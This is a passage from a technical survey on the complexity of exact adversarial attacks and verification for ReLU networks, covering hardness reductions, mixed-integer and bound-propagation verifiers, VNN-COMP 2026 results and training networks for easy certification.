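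In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) proposed a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks any instance, and small random noise then changes its numbers. The smoothed running time is the expected running time over the noise, for the instance that makes this expectation largest. They proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. Manthey and Roeglin explain in a survey that an algorithm with a small smoothed running time may still have slow instances, but one is extremely unlikely to encounter them if there is any noise.

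Soltanalian shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption explained below, hard ReLU networks are not isolated exceptions that slightly imprecise weights would be enough to avoid. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a network, and every weight and constant in it then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The results are rounded to a fixed number of bits and limited to the range from −2 to 2. A complete verifier must then correctly decide whether the noisy network gives any input in a given box a score above a given threshold.

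### A gap that grows with the formula

The construction again starts from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and represents variables and literals as in the 11-ReLU network. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- For each of the three literals, one ReLU computes max(0, literal − ½), which the network multiplies by 2/3.
- One ReLU computes max(0, average of the three literals − 1/3), which the network subtracts.

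On inputs of 0 and 1, the subtraction exactly cancels the extra credit for a second or third true literal.

| True literals in the clause | From the literal ReLUs | Subtracted | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Fractional inputs do not help the attacker. Compare an input with the corner obtained by rounding every coordinate to 0 or 1. Moving a coordinate away from the corner by some amount costs a third of that amount for every clause in which the variable occurs. The attacker can recover at most the same third, and only in clauses that are false at the corner. Rounding therefore never lowers the score, and the maximum over the whole box is

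(m − u*)/3

where u* is the smallest number of false clauses that any assignment can achieve.

In the previous section's reductions, a single false clause made the difference between "yes" and "no". Soltanalian instead uses Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, even when the formula is known to be one of these two kinds. This is a strong result, because a random assignment leaves only an eighth of the clauses false on average.

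For m = 64, the smallest size the proof allows, a satisfiable formula gives a maximum of 64/3 ≈ 21.33. In the other case, at least 6.4 clauses are false, so the maximum is at most 57.6/3 = 19.2. The threshold is halfway between the two, at 19m/60 ≈ 20.27, which leaves a margin of m/60 ≈ 1.07 on either side.

As before, the attacker starts from the center of the box, where the score is −m/6, about −10.67. The attacker can easily get close to the threshold, since a random corner scores about 18.67 on average. Crossing it requires an assignment that satisfies more than 95% of the clauses, which exists only if the formula is of the satisfiable kind.

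### What noise does to the answer

Soltanalian sets σ to 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, while most of the weights lie between 1/3 and 1 in size. For m = 64 the network has about 900 weights and constants. Each can shift the score by at most a fixed multiple of its own noise, whatever the input. These worst-case effects add up to at most about 0.57 on average, roughly half the margin. Because the total is a sum of many independent terms, it rarely strays far from its average. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03% for m = 64 and less than 10⁻⁴³ for m = 800.

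This works because the margin and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m. The 11-ReLU construction has a gap of 1 regardless of the formula's length, so the noise level this argument allows would shrink as the network grew. Soltanalian tests both cases on networks made of up to 128 independent blocks of 32 ReLUs. When every block contributed to the gap, the noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the answer half the time stayed near 0.0011. When only one block contributed, that level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as the network grew from 1 block to 128.

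The networks tolerate more noise than the proof needs. Another experiment set σ to 0.042, more than 80 times the value in the theorem. A single block kept its correct answer about 70% of the time, and 128 blocks together did so 99% of the time. At σ = 0.063, the noise pushed the maximum systematically in one direction, and adding blocks no longer made the answer reliable. Each block has only three inputs, so these networks are easy to solve exactly. The experiments therefore measure how often the answer stays correct but provide no evidence about running time.

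### From noisy networks to BPP

BPP is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm using random coin flips can solve with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as desired. Most theorists expect that BPP equals P and does not contain NP.

Suppose that some complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network. The following algorithm would then decide which kind of formula it has been given:

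1. Build the network for the formula.
2. Add random noise to every weight and constant.
3. Run the verifier for at most 100 times its expected running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier finds an input above the threshold, and "not satisfiable" otherwise.

The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most 0.03%. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, because a running time exceeds 100 times its average with at most that probability. Approximating Gaussian noise on a computer adds at most another 1%. The total error probability is far below 1/3, so an NP-hard problem would have a fast randomized algorithm, and NP would be contained in BPP.

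The argument also applies to verifiers that are fast only some of the time. Suppose that for every network, a verifier finished within some polynomial time limit on at least one in ten noisy copies. One could then draw up to 50 noisy copies and use the answer from the first on which it finished. The chance that it finishes on none of them is about 0.5%, and the chance that noise has changed the answer on any of them is at most 1.7%. So if NP is not inside BPP, then for every complete verifier and every polynomial time limit, there are networks for which the verifier exceeds the limit on more than 90% of the noisy copies.

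None of this shows that trained networks are near such a neighborhood. The theorem assumes a worst-case starting network and adds noise only afterwards, whereas training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data. Soltanalian states that the result does not predict how long verification takes on networks trained on data from a particular distribution. The result also does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms when training creates large margins, when only a limited number of neurons can switch between active and inactive, or when the number of inputs is fixed.

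## Checking how the hardness depends on network size and input dimension

Some restrictions make exact attacks easy in every case, so NP-hardness doesn't protect a classifier that meets them. The simplest example is a linear classifier, whose score is w₁x₁ + ... + w_dx_d + b. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best by moving every input by ε in the direction that helps. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is the absolute score divided by that sum. For L2 the divisor is the length of the weight vector, and for L1 it is the largest absolute weight. Near (0, 1), the two-neuron network from the first section has the score x₁ + x₂ − 2, so the three distances are 0.5, 0.71 and 1, as before.

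If the score also contains squares and products of two inputs, the classifier is a degree-2 polynomial threshold function, and the difficulty depends on the norm. In L2 the attacker maximizes a quadratic function over a ball, which is the trust-region problem and can be solved in polynomial time. In L∞ the exact problem is NP-hard, by a reduction from Max-Cut. Given a graph, the classifier has one input xᵢ per node, and its score is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all edges. The attack starts with every input at ½, where the score is 0, and has radius ½. Because the score is convex, it is maximized at a corner of the cube. There, the score equals the number of edges between nodes set to 0 and nodes set to 1, so maximizing it solves Max-Cut.

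### Networks with few ReLUs

An exact attack on a ReLU network is easy if the network has few ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange derive this directly from their proof that reachability is in NP, because an attacker can try every combination of active ReLUs and solve one linear program for each. A network with 20 ReLUs has 1,048,576 combinations, regardless of its input dimension.

Only the ReLUs that can switch within the radius can add to the number of linear programs needed. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* sorts neurons into those that are always active near a given input, always inactive, or able to be either. In the two-neuron network, at (0, 1) with radius 0.4, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so one linear program is enough. At (−1, 0) with radius 1.4, both neurons can switch, so all four combinations need checking. If only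 20 of a network's 10,000 ReLUs can switch within the radius, the check takes at most about a million linear programs.

### Restrictions that leave the problem hard

The 3-SAT construction with a single hidden layer already showed that a shallow network can be hard to attack. Its weights and constants come from a short list that includes ½, but the hardness doesn't depend on those particular numbers. Sälzer and Lange show that, for any two positive fractions c and d, reachability is still NP-hard when the only weights and constants allowed are −c, 0 and d.

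With c = d = 1, the gadget that forces an input to be true or false becomes

1 − max(0, −x) − max(0, x) = 1 − |x|

which is 0 only at x = −1 and x = 1. These two values now stand for false and true. For other choices of c and d, the two values are −d/c² and 1/c. The network makes any further constants it needs by sending d through a chain of neurons, each of which multiplies it by −c. The proof places conditions on many outputs at once, so it covers reachability in general and not specifically attacks on a two-class network. In another version, every neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weights, and the problem is again NP-hard.

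Practical networks easily meet these requirements, as Sälzer and Lange remark, but that does not make them hard to attack. The two-neuron network also has positive and negative weights, and attacking it takes at most four linear programs.

The deep networks that Bournez and colleagues proved hard to verify in November 2026 are four neurons wide and have only four inputs. Four inputs are too few to give each variable its own, so the proof packs a long string of bits into the digits of one number. It writes the number in base 4, with the digit 3 for true and 1 for false. The string true, false, true becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. Numbers whose first digit after the point is 1 are at most ½, and those whose first digit is 3 are above ¾. A continuous function can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap between them, so a few layers can read the first digit, and later layers can read the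 next digit the same way. Binary digits leave no gap, since 0.0111... and 0.1000... are the same number.

The attacker may also pick a number with forbidden digits, such as 0.22 in base 4, which is 0.625 in decimal and lies in the gap. No ReLU network can convert all such numbers into valid ones, because a continuous function from the whole cube to the valid numbers must be constant. Bournez and colleagues have the network detect them instead. One of the network's four coordinates is a flag that starts at 0, rises as soon as the network reads a forbidden digit, and never falls.

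This kind of hardness depends on extremely precise inputs. An assignment to 100 variables takes 200 binary digits, while image files usually store 8 bits per color value. Four 8-bit values have about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

### Counting regions

Few inputs do make exact attacks easy if the number of layers is also fixed. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a line if there are two inputs, along a plane if there are three, and along a hyperplane in general. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons, these hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

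C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

regions for d inputs. For two neurons and two inputs this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, the four rows of the table in the first section. For fixed d the sum grows like n^d, which also serves as a rough upper limit. As before, the number of regions never exceeds 2ⁿ.

For one hidden layer with 100 ReLUs, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Rough limit | Largest possible number of regions | Time at a million regions per second |
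|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 5,051 | 5 milliseconds |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 7 months |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Froese and colleagues extend the count to deeper networks with an algorithm that works through the layers in order. Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of the network's input, so the second layer's ReLUs also switch along hyperplanes and cut the region into smaller ones. For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, the algorithm lists all the regions in time n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the network's description. A linear program then finds the highest score in the part of each region that the attacker can reach. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, there are at most about 26 million regions. With five such layers, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁸.

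For an attack, d is the number of inputs that the attacker may change, because the others are constants. If the attacker may change every pixel of a 28 × 28 grayscale image, d is 784, which is the last row of the table. But if the attacker may change only two pixels, d is 2. If the attacker can also choose which two, there are 306,936 possible pairs, and checking them all takes at most about 1.6 billion linear programs for a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs.

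### Why a small number of inputs is not enough

Polynomial time for every fixed d can still be slow, because d appears in the exponent. With ten inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound n^d by 1,024. A better algorithm would take f(d)·N^c steps, where N is the length of the instance, f is any function and c doesn't depend on d, and a problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable in d. Exact attacks are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of ReLUs k, since solving 2^k linear programs is enough and extra inputs only make each program longer.

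Froese and colleagues proved that the same is very unlikely for the number of inputs. Their proof starts from Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph with n nodes contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. Trying every group of k nodes takes roughly n^k steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that takes f(k)·n^c steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for Clique. Theorists write FPT ≠ W[1] for the assumption that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm.

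The reduction from 3-SAT cannot show W[1]-hardness with respect to input dimension, because it uses one input per variable. In a reduction from Clique that shows this, the number of inputs may depend only on the clique size k, not on the size of the graph. Froese and colleagues use a version of Clique in which every node has one of k colors and the clique must contain one node of each color. Their network has one input per color, and the value of that input selects a node of that color.

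Take three colors with two nodes each. The red nodes get the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. These numbers form a Sidon set, which means that no two pairs have the same sum. For each node with number w, the network adds the following function of the input x for that node's color to the score:

max(0, 8(x − w) + 1) − 2·max(0, 8(x − w)) + max(0, 8(x − w) − 1)

This is a narrow spike with height 1 at x = w that falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛. Each edge adds a similar spike, twice as wide, that depends on the sum of two inputs. If red node 2 and green node 8 are connected, there is a spike where the red and green inputs add up to 10. No other pair of red and green nodes has that sum.

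Each of the three inputs and each of the three pairs of colors can contribute at most 1, so the score is at most 6. It can reach 6 if the graph has a clique with one node of each color, and is at most 5 otherwise. This becomes an attack if the threshold is 6 and every input starts at 0, where the score is 0. An L∞ radius of 21 then lets the attacker reach every node's number. For a graph with 1,000 nodes in ten colors, the network has only ten inputs but needs three ReLUs per node and three per edge.

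The problem gets harder with more hidden layers. Froese and colleagues show that with ℓ layers it is W[ℓ−1]-hard, where W[1] is the lowest class in the hierarchy W[1], W[2] and so on. If depth is unlimited, deciding whether a network's score can be positive is NP-hard even when the network has a single input.

### Running times after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

W[1]-hardness makes an algorithm with f(d)·N^c steps unlikely, but it does not rule out one with N^√d steps, which would be far faster than listing all regions. To rule that out too, Froese and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and showed that no algorithm then runs in f(d)·N^(o(d)) steps, where o(d) is anything that grows more slowly than d. Listing all regions would then be the best possible method for a fixed number of layers, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Weng and colleagues had already used the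 same hypothesis in their Corollary 3.2 to show that, for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm approximates the L1 boundary distance within the factor (1 − o(1)) ln n in 2^(o(n^c)) steps.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so neither result now supports any conclusion about running times. Both derivations are still valid, but they start from a false assumption. They no longer rule out faster attacks, though such attacks may not exist. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they need only P ≠ NP. W[1]-hardness also stands, and it still rules out fixed-parameter algorithms if FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied both of these assumptions, so theorists have lost one reason to believe them, but its failure does not refute either.

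The Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, can replace it for many purposes. It states that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. A running time of 2^(L^0.99) would violate the hypothesis, but 2^(L/log L) would not. The new 3-SAT algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every fixed c below 1.

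Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give a rule for applying the Satisfiability Hypothesis to other problems. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas with s variables and clauses in total into instances of another problem of size at most about s^b. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm then solves the other problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps on instances of size N. The rule also works if N measures only one aspect of the instance, and it then excludes even algorithms whose running time has an additional factor polynomial in the instance's length.

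Brunner and colleagues don't discuss neural networks, but their rule applies to them. The one-hidden-layer network for a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2n + m ReLUs, which is at most 2s, so b = 1. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no exact attack on networks with N ReLUs always finishes within 2^(N^0.99) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. Trying every set of active neurons takes 2^N linear programs, so the exponents of the lower and upper bounds are close. A defender can cite this hypothesis instead of the refuted one to argue that exact attacks take nearly exponential time in the worst case.

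The rule also yields a substitute for Weng and colleagues' corollary, although none of these papers derives it. For a fixed ratio such as 0.99 ln n, the known reduction from 3-SAT to approximate set cover and the reduction from set cover to a network each increase the size by at most a fixed power. The Satisfiability Hypothesis therefore still rules out running times of 2^(n^c) for some c above 0, though c may be smaller than before.

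A variant of Clique is a better starting point for the bound by Froese and colleagues. In k×k Clique, the nodes form a k×k grid, and the clique must contain one node from each row. There are k^k ways to choose the nodes, so trying them all takes about 2^(k log k) steps. Szeider's k×k Clique Hypothesis states that no algorithm reduces the exponent to o(k log k). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to refute this, because translating the grid problem into a formula produces either too many variables or clauses that are too long.

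Molter also reports Szeider's proof that the k×k Clique Hypothesis rules out algorithms for ordinary Clique that take F(k)·n^(o(k)) steps, for any computable function F. Froese and colleagues had taken this result from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their network has as many inputs as the clique has nodes, and its size is polynomial in the size of the graph, so their f(d)·N^(o(d)) lower bound should also hold under the new hypothesis, at least for computable f. Neither Molter nor Froese and colleagues draw this inference, and it depends on a hypothesis that researchers have had very little time to try to refute.

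### What the new 3-SAT algorithms give an attacker

Like OpenAI's algorithm, the one Anthropic published in October 2026 is slower than older methods on every formula that anyone could write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm becomes faster. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the answer is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, even after several improvements to the algorithm. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

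Better constants would not close the gap. Majdoddin defines a broad class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and estimates that none of them can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

An attacker also couldn't use the reductions directly, because they turn formulas into networks and the attacker would have to turn a network into a formula. This is possible, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, but it is inefficient. A hidden layer with 100 inputs and 100 ReLUs has 10,000 weights. Expressing one multiplication by a 32-bit weight in logical clauses takes at least a few hundred extra variables, so the whole formula has about 3 million or more. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^(V/1,000) steps for V variables would take 2^3,000 steps on a formula with 3 million variables, while trying every set of active neurons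 requires solving at most 2¹⁰⁰ linear programs.

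## Running an exact attack with a solver

An exact attacker usually writes the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gives it to a commercial solver such as Gurobi. This avoids translating the network into a formula or solving a linear program for every set of active neurons. The solver can rule out billions of these sets at once by solving a single linear program. Whether the attack takes a second or never finishes depends mostly on how often the solver can do this.

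### One ReLU as four inequalities

As before, let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and h the value that leaves it. Suppose that z always lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
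h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and the first line then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z ≤ 0. So a is the same bit used as the witness in the proof that the problem is in NP.

Sälzer and Lange note that the encoding needs finite bounds for every neuron, and that these are guaranteed to exist only if every input is bounded. Restricting the search to a fixed radius bounds every input.

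The solver starts by relaxing the problem, which means that it lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The point (z, h) can then lie anywhere in a triangle between the graph of the ReLU and the straight line

h = u(z − l)/(u − l)

which meets the graph at z = l and z = u. What remains is an ordinary linear program. It is quick to solve but allows outputs that the real neuron never produces. Tighter bounds make the triangle smaller.

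### The nearest adversarial example to (−1, 0)

In the two-neuron network from the first section, a plain gradient search makes no progress from (−1, 0). Suppose the attacker happens to know that (1, 0) gets the answer "yes" at L∞ distance 2, and now wants the nearest adversarial example. It is enough to search within radius 2, where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −5 and 3. The task is to minimize the distance t subject to

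−t ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ t and −t ≤ x₂ ≤ t
h₁ + h₂ − 2 ≥ 0

and the four inequalities for each neuron, with l = −5 and u = 3.

If the solver relaxes both neurons, the smallest possible t is 0. At the starting point both sums are −1, so the real neurons output 0, but the triangle lets each of them output up to 1.5. Zero is a valid but useless lower bound on the distance. The solver therefore uses a method called branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case with a₁ = 1 and one with a₁ = 0, relaxes only the second neuron in each, and splits again where necessary.

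| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|
| relaxed | relaxed | 0 |
| active | relaxed | 0.75 |
| inactive | relaxed | 0.67 |
| active | inactive | 1.5 |
| active | active | 2 |

The fourth row has no relaxed neurons, so its solution, (0.5, 1.5), is a real adversarial example. The solver can now discard every case that cannot improve on 1.5, including the last row.

The case with neuron 1 inactive is still open, because its lower bound is only 0.67. But the solver can now shrink the search to radius 1.5, where both sums are at most 2. If neuron 1 outputs 0, neuron 2 has to output 2, which it can do only at (0.5, −1.5). That point is also at distance 1.5, so the boundary distance is 1.5.

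Solving all four linear programs directly would have been less work with two neurons, but in a network with 100 neurons, discarding a case after ten splits rules out 2⁹⁰ possible sets of active neurons.

The objective is also linear for L1. It is quadratic for L2, which solvers can handle, and none of the three norms needs additional binary variables.

### Only neurons that can switch need a binary variable

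Only neurons that can switch on or off within the radius add cases to check. The mixed-integer encoding needs a binary variable only for these unstable neurons. The solver replaces every other neuron, called stable, with h = z if it is always on or h = 0 if it is always off.

MIPVerify, the program that Tjeng and colleagues built on this encoding, first tries to prove that as many neurons as possible are stable. It begins with interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. If that doesn't determine the sign of z, it solves linear programs to get tighter bounds.

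*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which interval arithmetic is too rough. An input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons that compute 2 + x and 2 − x. Interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, but it is always 4. If a later neuron receives this sum minus 3.5, interval arithmetic puts its input between −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron seems able to switch between inactive and active, although its input is always 0.5.

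Tjeng and colleagues tested MIPVerify on classifiers for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used an L∞ radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples that a heuristic attack finds. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the damage any attack within the radius could do.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Not provably stable (average) | Mean time per image |
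|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The solver took the longest on the network with 500 ReLUs. The two small convolutional networks have the same layout, but the solver took almost 40 times as long on the adversarially trained one as on the other. The time also depends on how many wrong classes the bounds can exclude in advance, and they excluded none for the network with 500 ReLUs.

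For the small certified network, MIPVerify processed the whole test set in about ten hours on eight processor cores. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images (counting those the network already misclassified) and certificates for the rest. On a network with 107,496 units trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, it reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images.

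Good bounds make the solver much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the mean time for the small certified network rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

### Branch and bound with bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every case is too slow on large networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN usually replaces these linear programs with bound propagation, which needs little more than matrix multiplication and can process many cases at once on a GPU.

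Bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper one is the top of the triangle, and the lower one is h = αz for some α between 0 and 1. The program works backward from the score, replacing each neuron with its upper line if the neuron raises the score and with its lower line if the neuron lowers it. The result is a single linear function of the input that is never below the true score. Its maximum over a box is easy to find by setting each input to the end of its range that gives the larger value. The program also adjusts each α by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

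Take (−1, 0) again, now with radius 1.4, where no adversarial example exists. Both sums lie between −3.8 and 1.8. The interval estimate in the first section allowed a score as high as 1.6. Replacing each neuron by its upper line gives

score ≤ (9/28)(2x₁ + 7.6) − 2

which is at most 0.7, since x₁ is at most 0.4. This is better, but still not a proof, so the program splits on the first neuron. If it is inactive, the second neuron can contribute at most 1.8, and the score is at most −0.2. If it is active, the bound is still 0.7, and the program splits on the second neuron. The two resulting cases have maximum scores of −1.2 and −0.2. Every bound is now negative, which certifies the input. The case with the first neuron inactive never needed a second split.

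A split also adds a condition on the input, such as z ≥ 0 when a neuron is active. The β in the program's name comes from a way to use this condition without a linear program. For z ≥ 0, the method adds β·z to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. The bound stays valid for every input that meets the condition, and a well-chosen β may lower its maximum over the whole box.

If the bounds don't settle a case, the program keeps splitting until no unstable neurons remain or time runs out. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

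### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. For each problem, a verifier tries to produce a certificate or a counterexample, which for a robustness problem is an adversarial example. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It also won the year before, among the seven programs ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

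| Networks | Size | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas turned into networks | up to 100 inputs | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
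| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Networks from certified training | 7-layer convolutional networks | 6 min on average | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems come from the original Reluplex experiments, where some took days and others never finished. The 3-SAT networks use essentially the construction from the hardness proof, yet four programs solved all 100 of them. Random formulas with at most 100 variables are evidently too small to show the worst-case difficulty implied by the proof.

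A network's size alone does not reliably predict how hard its problems are. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers also contain nonlinear functions other than ReLU. The organizers of the transformer benchmark and the two residual-network benchmarks had removed images that simple bounds could certify, so the table understates how many ordinary images a verifier can handle.

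A program called ACT reported certificates for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that it outperformed α,β-CROWN, because the benchmark has few or no problems with known adversarial examples and so may not reveal false certificates. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

An attacker doesn't need special expertise to get such a tool. α,β-CROWN is public, and two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems.

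### A timeout also leaves the defender without a certificate

An exact attack that runs out of time yields neither an adversarial example for the attacker nor a certificate for the defender. The attacker can then try heuristic attacks and needs only one to succeed. An incomplete verifier can still give the defender a certificate, but the radius it certifies may be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best L∞ radius certified by such verifiers was on average less than half the true distance.

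In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for an L∞ radius of 2/255, or two brightness levels out of 255. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong heuristic attacks, failed on 72.41% of the test images, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A defender cannot tell from these results whether the network is robust on most of that 72% or the attacks missed many adversarial examples.

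Solvers also time out on networks designed for certification. Before the 2026 competition, the certified-training benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 2,994 problems (5%), including 14% of those for the worst network. The 60 competition problems include 18 of these timeouts, which partly explains why so many stayed unsolved.

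Even a finished certificate normally describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks with backdoors that depend on these numerical details. MIPVerify missed two of the backdoors and wrongly reported that the networks were robust on 97% of inputs. Because of rounding, an adversarial example close to the decision boundary may also stop working on different hardware or software. VNN-COMP therefore runs every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of the network software.

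### Training networks to be easy to verify

Defenders who want certificates often train the network so that a verifier can finish. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for unstable neurons to the training objective:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative when the bounds have opposite signs, so the neuron may switch between active and inactive. The penalty is about 1 for l = −2 and u = 2, and about −1 for l = 1 and u = 2. Training therefore pushes each neuron to stay either active or inactive around each training image.

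They also simplified the network by pushing weights toward zero, deleting the smallest ones and removing ReLUs that rarely switched. On MNIST with radius 0.1, MIPVerify could certify only 19 of the first 100 test images for a network trained with plain adversarial training, even with an hour per image. These changes raised the share to 91.58% of all test images, with a limit of two minutes per image. Adding the stability penalty raised it to 94.33% and cut the mean solving time from 6.4 to 0.5 seconds. Over all these steps, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.68%.

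The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy more on CIFAR-10 with radius 8/255, from 50.69% to 40.45%, while raising the certified share from 7.09% to 20.27%.

Melis and colleagues use a newer method, in which an adversarially trained network is the teacher for a second network of the same design. The student learns to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. Training also penalizes the worst result that interval arithmetic allows within the radius.

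| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Withstands AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

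The zeros are estimates from ten images per teacher. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the student loses 9.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, but at most 3.3% of the test images withstand AutoAttack and lack a certificate.

The same training makes exact attacks faster, because the attacker can run the same verifier. This doesn't help the attacker on a certified image, which has no adversarial example within the radius. On other images, the exact attack is now more likely to finish, so the defender loses whatever protection the attack's long running time provided.

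A defender could instead try to make exact attacks slower. ReluSplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. They use it to create harder tests for verifiers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in the ReluSplitter benchmark, although other leading programs failed to solve some. Even if the rewriting stopped every exact attack, the network would still have the same adversarial examples, and a gradient attack could still search for them.

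## Measuring how close fast attacks come to the exact answer

A heuristic attack gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance, but it is fast because each step of a gradient attack takes about as long as a few runs of the network. Two studies measured how loose this bound is by running an exact attack on the same images. The larger study used small networks and found that the best of seven fast attacks overestimated the distance by 2 to 5% on average.

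### How heuristic attacks search

The fast gradient method takes a single step, changing each input coordinate by the full radius, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error according to the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed radius, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point.

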